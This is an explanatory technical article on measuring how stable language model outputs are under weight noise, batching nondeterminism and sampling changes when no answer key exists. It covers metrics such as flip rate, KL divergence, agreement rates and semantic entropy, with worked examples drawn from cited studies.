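# Measuring the stability of language model answers under weight noise and sampling changes when no answer key exists

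## What can be measured without an answer key

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its choice of token depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. The same prompt may produce a different answer if the weights change slightly, if the hardware adds numbers in a different order, or if the software picks tokens with a different random draw. Measuring stability means finding out how often and how much the answer changes under such disturbances. With an answer key, evaluators could grade the answers before and after a disturbance. Much of what people ask language models to do has no answer key, so evaluators compare the outputs with each other.

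### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this problem decades before language models existed. They call a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) gathered 694 publications on the subject and call the problem a bottleneck, because tools can generate test inputs automatically but a person often still has to judge each output. For some programs, a person can't do that either, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Barr and colleagues quote a description of these "non-testable" programs as those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place".

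They also define a ground truth, an oracle that always gives the right answer, though they concede that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. They use it to grade the oracles people have. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both.

The lack of an answer key is a serious problem in testing language models. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) starts with an easy case, sentiment analysis, where people can label each input positive or negative and count any mismatch as a failure. Even there, testers may not have enough labels. Failures can be rare and can depend on small differences in phrasing, so testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in a model. A team that adopts a ready-made model also usually has no labelled data to test it with, because it never had to collect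 any for training.

Most tasks are harder to check than sentiment classification. Two good summaries of an article may not share a sentence, and Terragni notes that human labellers may disagree about what a correct output looks like. The requirement itself is often vague too. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the examples of requiring a model to be helpful, unbiased or faithful to retrieved evidence, all of which are hard to turn into an exact check.

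### From weights to a chosen token

Given a prompt, the model uses its weights to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

where z(i) is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting the user can choose. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* works this through for a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At T = 1 these become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

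Something then has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Random sampling draws according to the probabilities, so "the" comes out about a third of the time, and a number called the seed fixes the draw. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise "all" to 0.59, and raising it to 2 would bring it down to 0.35. The order of the words never changes, though, which is why temperature matters only when the software samples. (At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention "temperature zero" means greedy decoding.)

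The model adds each chosen token to its input before computing the next one. Changing one token therefore changes the input to every later step, and two answers that first differ at the tenth token may have little in common by the hundredth.

### What disturbs the output

Some perturbations act on the weights. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The experimenter sets the width of the curve, and a seed makes the draw repeatable. Rounding, or quantisation, moves each weight to the nearest value on a coarser grid. Engineers use it to make models smaller and cheaper to run. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) includes both among nine families of perturbation, with rounding ranging from 8 bits per weight (mild) to 3 (severe).

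A bit flip is a change in a single binary digit in memory, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, caused by an accident or an attack. How much it changes a weight depends heavily on which digit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the last digit of a weight of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the leading digit of the exponent gives roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸.

The output can also change even if the weights stay the same. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, relays a paper that attributes differences between runs mainly to varying server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together, rather than to rounding alone. The remaining sources of change are the sampling seed and temperature, which, unlike the others, are meant to vary the output.

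### What to compare the output with

Without an answer key, the disturbed output must be compared with something else. There are four candidates, and most have a counterpart in the software literature that Barr and colleagues review.

| Compared with | What differs | Nearest idea in software testing |
|---|---|---|
| The undisturbed model | Weights or computation | Regression testing against an earlier version |
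| Another run of the same model | The seed, or nothing deliberate | Repeated execution |
| The output for a transformed input | The prompt, in a known way | Metamorphic testing |
| Another model | Nearly everything except the prompt | Pseudo-oracle, differential testing |

Regression testing assumes, as Barr and colleagues spell out, that the earlier version of the software can serve as an oracle for what it already did. This is a large assumption for a language model, because the undisturbed model's answer is a fixed reference for measuring change but may itself be wrong.

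A pseudo-oracle is an alternative program written independently, for example by a second team in another programming language. A copy of a model with rounded weights isn't independent, because it shares almost everything with the original. A model from a different developer comes closer. Metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs relate as they should when the input changes in a known way, needs only one model.

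### What counts as the same

Two outputs can match at one level and differ at another. The finest level is token probabilities. A disturbance may change these while the text stays identical, but an evaluator needs the model itself or an interface that returns probabilities to detect the change. Exact text is easier to get and still very strict, because one changed comma counts as a difference. A looser rule compares only the extracted answer, so "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer". The loosest rule compares meaning.

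A model can look very stable or very unstable depending on whether its extracted answers or its raw text are compared. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, all now old, ten times each at temperature zero. One task was to pick the humorous edit of a band or film name. GPT-4o gave the same extracted answer in all ten runs on 95.2% of the questions, but its raw text was not identical across all ten runs for any question.

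The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so checking whether two answers match is trivial, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out. This probably explains much of the format's appeal for stability studies. Extracting the letter from a longer response still takes some care, and Atil and colleagues warn that their own extraction code has many hard-coded parts.

Comparing the meanings of answers requires a judge, usually another model. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), outputs varied as strings in about 1% to 7% of cases, but a language model acting as judge counted more than 99% as the same. The second figure depends on how reliable the judge is. Terragni acknowledges the same problem in his group's tests, where the similarity score effectively became part of the oracle.

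### The measures

Here p denotes the reference model's probabilities at some position in the text, and q denotes the perturbed model's. They are comparable only if both models are given the same preceding tokens. Felicio ensures this by teacher forcing, in which the perturbed model predicts each next token of a fixed text that either the reference model generated or the experimenter supplied. This isolates the effect at each position but doesn't measure how changes accumulate when the perturbed model generates text freely.

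**Flip rate** is the share of positions at which the most probable token changes:

flip rate = (number of positions where the top token of p ≠ the top token of q) / (number of positions)

The same count works for final answers, using questions instead of positions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses "flips" more narrowly, for answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse, so counting them requires an answer key. The paper's "AllFlips" measure also includes changes from one wrong answer to another, so it needs no key. Including those changes raised the count by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

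**Agreement rate** is the share of outputs that match under whatever rule of sameness the evaluator has stated. In the version that Atil and colleagues use, a question counts only if all its runs match:

agreement rate = (number of questions where all n outputs are the same) / (number of questions)

Some measures score a question 1 if every run gives the same answer and 0 otherwise, while others use the fraction of pairs of runs that match. If nine runs out of ten agree and one does not, the question scores 0 by the first rule and 0.80 (36 of 45 pairs) by the second. The first rule also gets stricter with every extra run, so its scores for ten runs and for three runs can't be compared directly.

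**Margin** is the gap in probability between the first and second choice:

margin = p(first) − p(second)

The margin is 0.11 in the four-word example. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* gives a case with probabilities of 0.43 and 0.425, a margin of 0.005, where a tiny numerical difference could determine the output. Exact ties also occur, because 16-bit logits can take only coarsely spaced values. Felicio found ties at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps.

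**Total variation (TV)** adds up the changes in probability over all tokens v and halves the sum, since whatever one token loses another gains:

TV = ½ Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|

It runs from 0 to 1, and a TV of 0.08 means that 8% of the probability has moved to other tokens.

**KL divergence** averages the log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the reference:

KL = Σᵥ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

KL is measured in nats when it uses the natural logarithm. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) notes that it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It has no upper limit, and swapping p and q changes its value. For a whole text, evaluators average TV and KL over the positions. They often save storage by keeping only the most likely tokens. For a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, *Displacement Is Not Direction* reports that one full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes, compared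 with 480 bytes for the top 60 tokens. Truncating the distribution can have little effect on the results. When Felicio kept the top 64 tokens and grouped the rest together, the full-vocabulary values were typically only 0.3% higher for KL and 0.1% higher for TV.

None of these formulas requires a correct answer. Dutta and colleagues distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which measure how far a compressed model has moved from the original. Stability is likewise separate from correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in every run has an agreement rate of 1.

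### The measures on a small example

Three tokens are enough to see how the measures come apart. Each row below shows one position before and after a perturbation.

| Reference p | Perturbed q | Margin of p | TV | KL (nats) | Top token changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | (0.42, 0.48, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.014 | Yes |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.82, 0.13, 0.05) | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.036 | No |
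| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | (0.58, 0.32, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.015 | No |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.28 | No |

In the first two rows, the same amount of probability moves from the first token to the second, so TV is 0.08 in both. The top token changes only in the row where the two probabilities started close together. KL is about two and a half times larger in the row where the top token stays the same, because KL responds to proportional change, and going from 0.05 to 0.13 is a much larger proportional increase than going from 0.40 to 0.48.

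A short proof by Felicio shows that the top token can change only if TV is at least half the margin. For a new token to take the lead, the old leader's loss in probability plus the new token's gain must at least equal the margin, and neither amount can exceed TV. In the close race, TV had to be at least 0.05 and was 0.08, while in the lopsided one it would have had to be at least 0.425. Meeting this condition does not guarantee a change. In the third row, TV is also 0.08, but the probability moves towards the leader, so the top token stays the same.

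*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) points out that KL is sensitive to probabilities near zero, and the last row shows this weakness. Less probability moves there than in any other row, and it moves between two tokens, neither of which is the most likely. KL is still by far the highest in the table, because one token's probability has fallen by a factor of 500. The drop doesn't matter for greedy decoding, which would never produce the token, but a system that samples millions of times would produce it far less often.

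Each of these numbers also needs a baseline, which is the variation that occurs without any perturbation. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a compressed model as lossless for practical purposes if it stays within the natural variation between sampled runs of the original. That standard can be quite loose. Two independent draws from the unperturbed distribution (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) match 42% of the time, while one draw from it and one from the perturbed distribution (0.42, 0.48, 0.10) match 41% of the time. Detecting the perturbation from sampled tokens alone would take thousands of draws, even though it changes the output every time under greedy decoding.

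## The same prompt repeated at temperature zero

On most servers, a model with fixed weights doesn't always give the same answer to a repeated prompt, even though greedy decoding makes no random draws. To measure the effect of weight noise or a bit flip, an evaluator first has to know how much the answers vary without either.

### From rounding to a different sentence

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that keeps three decimal digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example,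 in which adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

Horace He and colleagues think a popular explanation for varying outputs is mostly wrong. According to this explanation, the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most language models, finish their work in an unpredictable order, so the GPU adds numbers in a different order each time and gets different sums. But multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a GPU gives results that match to the last bit, and the routines that compute a model's next token almost never let cores add numbers in the order they finish.

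The order of addition does change with the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When the batch is large, each core can work through a whole sum. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, hand them to different cores and add up the partial results. The standard routines are not batch-invariant, which means that their result for one request can depend on how many others share the batch. Users can neither see nor choose their batch. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that many servers also let requests join and leave between tokens. The order of addition may therefore change in the middle of an answer.

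The effect on the logits is tiny, and under greedy decoding it changes the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, over fixed texts with 32,640 token positions, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%). At all 62, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions overall. If those two tokens held all the probability, a gap of 0.05 would give them probabilities of about 51.2% and 48.8%.

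A flip rate well below 1% can still change most answers, because a single flip can change the text that follows. In a version of the model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had trained on school maths problems, batching changed the top token at 197 of roughly 30,000 steps. If flips were independent, an answer of the average length, 119 tokens, would have no flips with a probability of (1 − 197/30,000)¹¹⁹, or about 0.46. Then 54% of answers should differ somewhere, which is close to the measured 53.8%.

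### Eighty answers to one prompt

Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct completions. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two completions picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. They split at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, and an evaluator who compared meanings would see no difference at that point. The other versions came from later splits.

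After a switch to batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is good evidence that the original routines caused the variation, because the weights, the prompt and the decoding rule stayed the same. It is much weaker evidence of how often answers vary in general, since it covers one prompt on one model.

Batch invariance makes generation slower. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention routine reduced that to 42 seconds, still 1.6 times the standard time. He and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to code they had not yet optimised.

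Using a number format with more digits is another remedy. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their comparison on one GPU in three formats. The top token changed at 320 positions in bfloat16, 45 in float16 (which keeps three more binary digits) and none in 32-bit floats. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Greedy results differed between settings in the 16-bit formats, while 32-bit floats brought the variance close to zero but used roughly twice the memory.

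### Variation in the probabilities

Text shows numerical variation only when a token flips. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked underneath it, at the probabilities. They ran each test question 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions and recorded the range of each token's probability:

R(v) = (highest p(v) in any run) − (lowest p(v) in any run)

They compared runs only up to the first point where any of them diverged, so that the probabilities at each position followed the same text. The range can grow but not shrink as runs are added, so a range from 50 runs isn't comparable with one from ten.

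The experiment covered four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs and one from Huawei, all in bfloat16, with batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16. About 90% of the tracked probabilities had a range below 0.01%, and roughly 1% had a range of at least 5%. Many small ranges are to be expected, because the experiment tracked the ten most likely tokens at each step, and most of those have almost no probability to begin with. Among tokens with probabilities of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, the variation was substantial on every model and every GPU.

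The softmax function explains the pattern. Fu and colleagues found that the logits themselves vary by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. With only two tokens and a logit gap of g, the first has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

and a small change in g moves p by about p(1 − p) times that change. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.16 at p = 0.2 or 0.8, and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A shift of 0.1 in the gap, slightly more than the typical shift that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in bfloat16, would move a probability of 0.5 to 0.525 but one of 0.99 only to 0.991.

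Numerical variation also affects answers sampled at positive temperature, where it slightly changes the probabilities used to draw each token. An evaluator may be able to estimate how exposed an answer is to this variation from a single run, by counting the steps where the top two tokens had nearly equal probabilities. Fu and colleagues suggest this method but didn't test it.

Studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical logit shift changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64, and that batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics. Fu and colleagues measured the spread over 50 runs, whereas Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the shift between a text processed alone and the same text in a batch. Fu and colleagues also held the batch size fixed within each set of runs,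 so the number of requests can't be the only cause of the variation. Their companion questions differed in length, which may also have changed the order of addition.

### Total agreement rate

Before anyone had pinned down the cause, Atil and colleagues had measured the symptom on models that are now history. Their total agreement rate (TAR) is the strict form of the agreement rate, in which a question counts only if all N runs match. TARr@N compares the raw text and TARa@N the parsed answers. The tests covered eight multiple-choice tasks, with the seed fixed as well as the temperature. These are some of the results for ten runs when the prompt included a few worked examples:

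| Model and task | TARa@10 | TARr@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, European history | 94.5% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o, professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, college maths | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college maths | 7.0% | 0.0% |

TARr should never exceed TARa, because identical texts contain identical answers. But in one entry of the results without worked examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo has a TARr of 97.2% and a TARa of 95.6% on humorous name edits, so there is probably a mistake in either the extraction or the table. Anyone who reports both rates can easily check for this.

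Longer outputs agreed less, both as text and as answers, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance for the runs to diverge. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, since most of the models ran on other companies' servers. But Llama-3-8B was deterministic when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations. That fits the batching explanation, because nobody else's requests were changing the batch. The workshop version, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), limits the claim to hosted environments in its title, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*.

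The 2025 trials in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* similarly repeated multiple-choice questions ten times, but at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0. Random sampling alone could produce the variation in answers, so the results can't serve as a baseline for greedy decoding. On a general-knowledge test, nine models of 2 to 8 billion parameters answered consistently on an average of 69% of questions at temperature 0.3, 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0. Three larger models were consistent on 96% to 99% of questions at their best temperature.

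"Consistently" there means that at least nine of the ten answers matched, which is a much looser rule than requiring all ten to match. If each run independently gives a model's usual answer 95% of the time, a question has a 91% chance of passing the nine-in-ten rule but only a 60% chance of passing the ten-in-ten rule.

### Measuring the baseline first

Suppose an evaluator adds noise to the weights of the maths model described above, reruns the test and finds that 60% of the answers have changed. On a server where the batch size varies between 1 and 32, about 54% might have changed without the added noise. The evaluator can therefore learn very little about the effect of the noise from the 60% figure until they have also rerun the original model and counted its changes.

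As an "identity control", Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty processed every text alone twice before processing it in a batch. The two solo runs never differed in any valid experiment, so they could attribute all 62 flips to batching. An evaluator testing weight noise likewise needs to run the undisturbed model twice before running the noised copy once.

The control must match the main experiment closely. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch invariance sometimes occurs by accident. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 shifted the logit gap at about 54% of steps, while a batch of 32 never shifted it. At 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. Someone who measured the baseline at 512 tokens would conclude that the system was deterministic, and might then blame the perturbation for differences that batching caused at 384. The control must also use the same hardware,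 number format, output length and rule for deciding whether two answers are the same.

Removing the baseline variation is better still, where possible. This can be done by using batch-invariant routines, using 32-bit floats, or running one request at a time on an otherwise idle machine. If repeated runs of the undisturbed model then agree exactly, even a single changed token in the noised copy is an effect of the noise. Customers of a hosted model usually have none of these options and can only measure the baseline variation.

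Penalising near-ties during training makes answers more stable but does not solve the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty whenever the top two logits came too close. With the penalty, batching changed 38.1% of answers instead of 53.8%, but accuracy on the maths problems fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The largest numerical shifts stayed as large as before, so near-ties could still flip.

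### How many repeats

Ten runs are enough to detect common variation but will usually miss rare variation. If a share p of runs differs from the rest, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n has to be at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Share of runs that differ | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
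|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.8% (the split at token 103) | 92% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

If n runs of the same prompt all agree, the true share of differing runs is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For ten runs the exact bound is 26%, which is too high to call the system deterministic. For 1,000 runs it is 0.3%. Deciding whether a perturbed model's answers differ more often than its baseline's requires a significance test and usually even more runs.

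All of this assumes that the repeats are independent, and numerical variation can easily break that assumption. For a fixed batch and text length, the arithmetic gives the same result every time. A thousand repeats on an idle server may therefore be equivalent to one, and would not show how answers vary when the server is busy. Repeats have to cover the range of conditions that real users will meet. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a small example in which one prompt was run on Qwen3-8B alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a batch of 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer from the solo run, starting at token 58, so an evaluator who skipped that setting would have found no variation.

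## Answers sampled at different seeds and temperatures

At any temperature above zero, the software draws each token at random, so repeated answers would differ even on a computer with perfect arithmetic. Measuring how much a whole set of answers varies is therefore more informative than checking whether two answers match.

### Temperature, top-p and the seed

In the earlier example, where a model chose between "all", "the", "your" and "that", a lower temperature moved probability towards the most likely word and a higher one spread it more evenly. No temperature above zero rules out any word, and in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the unlikely ones can add up to a noticeable share of the probability.

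Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, removes the least likely tokens. The software sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, it would drop "that" and give the other three words probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. If the software applies temperature first, as Hydari and Iqbal describe, the same p = 0.9 keeps only two of the four words at T = 0.5 and all four at T = 2. A study that reports its temperature but not its top-p setting therefore omits part of what determined its answers.

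The seed determines the random numbers used to pick tokens. Hydari and Iqbal describe each draw as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1, where every token occupies a stretch as long as its probability. In the four-word example without top-p, "all" covers 0 to 0.44 and "the" covers 0.44 to 0.77, so if the software generates 0.5, it picks "the". A new seed changes these numbers but not the model's distribution over answers. Answers from different seeds at one temperature are therefore independent draws from the same distribution, while answers at different temperatures come from different distributions. Reusing a seed reproduces an answer only if the probabilities are also the same, and server batching can change them.

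### Three statistics for a set of answers

Suppose an evaluator samples n answers to one prompt and sorts them into groups that count as the same, with nᵢ answers in group i. Three statistics describe the result:

top share = (size of the largest group) / n

pairwise agreement = Σᵢ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

entropy = −Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) ln(nᵢ/n)

If ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the top share is 6/10 = 0.6. Pairwise agreement is (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 36/90 = 0.4, so two answers drawn at random without replacement match 40% of the time. The entropy is 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230, or about 0.90 nats. For ten answers, entropy ranges from zero when they all match to ln 10, or about 2.30, when they all differ.

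The −1 terms in the pairwise formula stop an answer from counting as a match for itself. Without them, the formula would give 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Including them makes the estimate unbiased, so its average over many repetitions approaches the true probability that two fresh answers match, however few answers each repetition uses.

| Split of ten answers | Top share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (nats) |
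|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.23 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The statistics can rank two prompts differently. The 5–5 split is less stable than the 6–3–1 split by top share, but more stable by pairwise agreement and entropy. Top share ignores how the minority answers are distributed, while entropy is the most sensitive to rare answers. Top share is probably the most relevant if a system will act on the majority answer. Pairwise agreement suits a comparison of the answers two users get to the same question.

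### Sampling error

Ten draws leave a lot of uncertainty. If an answer appears in six of them, the 95% interval for its true share is 26% to 88%. The top share also tends to be too high, because the evaluator chooses the largest group after seeing the draws. If a model gives two answers equally often, its true top share is 0.5, but the average across sets of ten draws would be 0.62.

Small samples tend to underestimate entropy because they miss rare answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ten-draw estimates with a 100-draw reference on five models. On a biomedical question set, the mean squared error of the ordinary formula was between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model. Their corrected formula reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83, which is still large. The 100-draw reference is also an estimate,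 because the true entropy is unknown.

One simple correction, Miller–Madow, adds (k − 1)/(2n) to the entropy, where k is the number of groups seen. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice answers. In the 6–3–1 example, it raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.00. Another, the Chao–Shen estimator from ecology, uses the number of answers that appeared exactly once to estimate the total probability of answers that haven't appeared yet. In the example, one of the ten answers appeared exactly once, so it estimates that probability at 10%, and the corrected entropy is 1.06.

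Another mistake is to treat all the answers to a set of prompts as independent. Suppose a model always refuses 50 of 100 requests and never refuses the other 50, and an evaluator samples 20 answers to each. The 2,000 answers give no more information about the refusal rate on requests of this kind than 100 answers would, because the last 19 for each request repeat the first. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points instead of the correct figure of about 5.

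The solution is to compute one number per prompt, average those numbers, and take the standard error from how much they differ between prompts:

standard error = (standard deviation across prompts) / √(number of prompts)

The evaluator can estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap that redraws whole prompts with all their answers attached. Pooling answers across questions inflates entropy. If a model answers 100 questions with perfect consistency and gives a different answer to each, every question has an entropy of zero, but the pooled answers have an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

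### Semantic entropy

Grouping free-text answers requires a way to decide which ones mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that most later work builds on or disputes. The method is meant to detect what the paper calls confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

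The method has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9 and a limit of the 50 likeliest tokens, changing only the seed.
2. Test pairs of answers for mutual entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A language model judges this in both directions, and the two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. The judge also sees the question, so "Paris" can entail "The capital of France is Paris".
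3. Build clusters. The first answer starts one. Each later answer joins a cluster if it is equivalent to that cluster's first member, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescale the totals to sum to one, and compute the entropy. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, use the share of answers in each cluster instead.

When calculated from cluster shares, the semantic entropy of ten answers in clusters of 6, 3 and 1 is 0.90 nats. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the one that uses probabilities. Step 3 saves work by checking only one member of each cluster, but it assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This may not hold with an imperfect entailment judge, so the clusters may depend on the order of the answers.

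Farquhar and colleagues needed answer keys to test whether high entropy predicted errors. They graded one low-temperature answer per question and computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The models tested are now old. The method also can't detect errors when a model repeats the same wrong answer, because the entropy is then low.

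For longer texts, they broke 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Without this step, two biographies that covered a person's family and career in a different order would have seemed to disagree about the facts.

### Accuracy, clustering errors and cost

The measured performance of semantic entropy depends on how the answers are graded. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) graded answers from two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with ROUGE, which scores word overlap with a reference answer, and with a language model acting as judge. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.751 on one model and 0.782 on the other with ROUGE, and 0.760 and 0.712 with the judge. Several rival methods' scores fell much more when the judge replaced ROUGE. But simple measures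 of answer length and its variation often did as well as semantic entropy, so part of what it detects may be measurable with much less computation. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy was still the strongest single method on trivia and biomedical questions.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of clustering error. A false split puts answers with the same meaning in different clusters, which exaggerates disagreement. A false merge puts answers with different meanings in the same cluster, which hides disagreement. If the group of three in the 6–3–1 example only paraphrased the group of six, the true split would be 9–1 and the entropy 0.33 instead of 0.90. Farquhar and colleagues reported a false split in their own clustering, which separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" because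 the year doesn't entail the exact date.

Findings differ widely on how reliably entailment models recognize answers with the same meaning. An audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that entailment clustering was 94% accurate on short factual answers. Most of the errors put differently worded admissions of ignorance into separate clusters. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) report much worse results in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They gave entailment models pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence stating the same fact, and the average similarity score was only 0.29. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers, had the opposite fault and gave contradictory answers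 an average similarity of 0.91.

These results are compatible because Hoche and colleagues picked pairs that would expose the weakness, while the audit did not select its clusters that way. Entailment clustering is probably more reliable for a model that always answers in one brief sentence than for one that alternates between a word and a paragraph. Hoche and colleagues also trained an encoder to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact. The best method using this encoder reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

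Entailment clustering fails almost completely on computer code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that the method put all the sampled programs in a single cluster for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts, so semantic entropy predicted errors at close to chance level. Grouping programs by what they do produced a much wider spread.

*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, acknowledges that several groupings of the same answers can be valid. It instructs the clustering model to treat recommendations of the same drug or the same drug class as equivalent. Two answers that name different drugs in one class could therefore count as agreement, which is reasonable for some purposes but not for writing a prescription.

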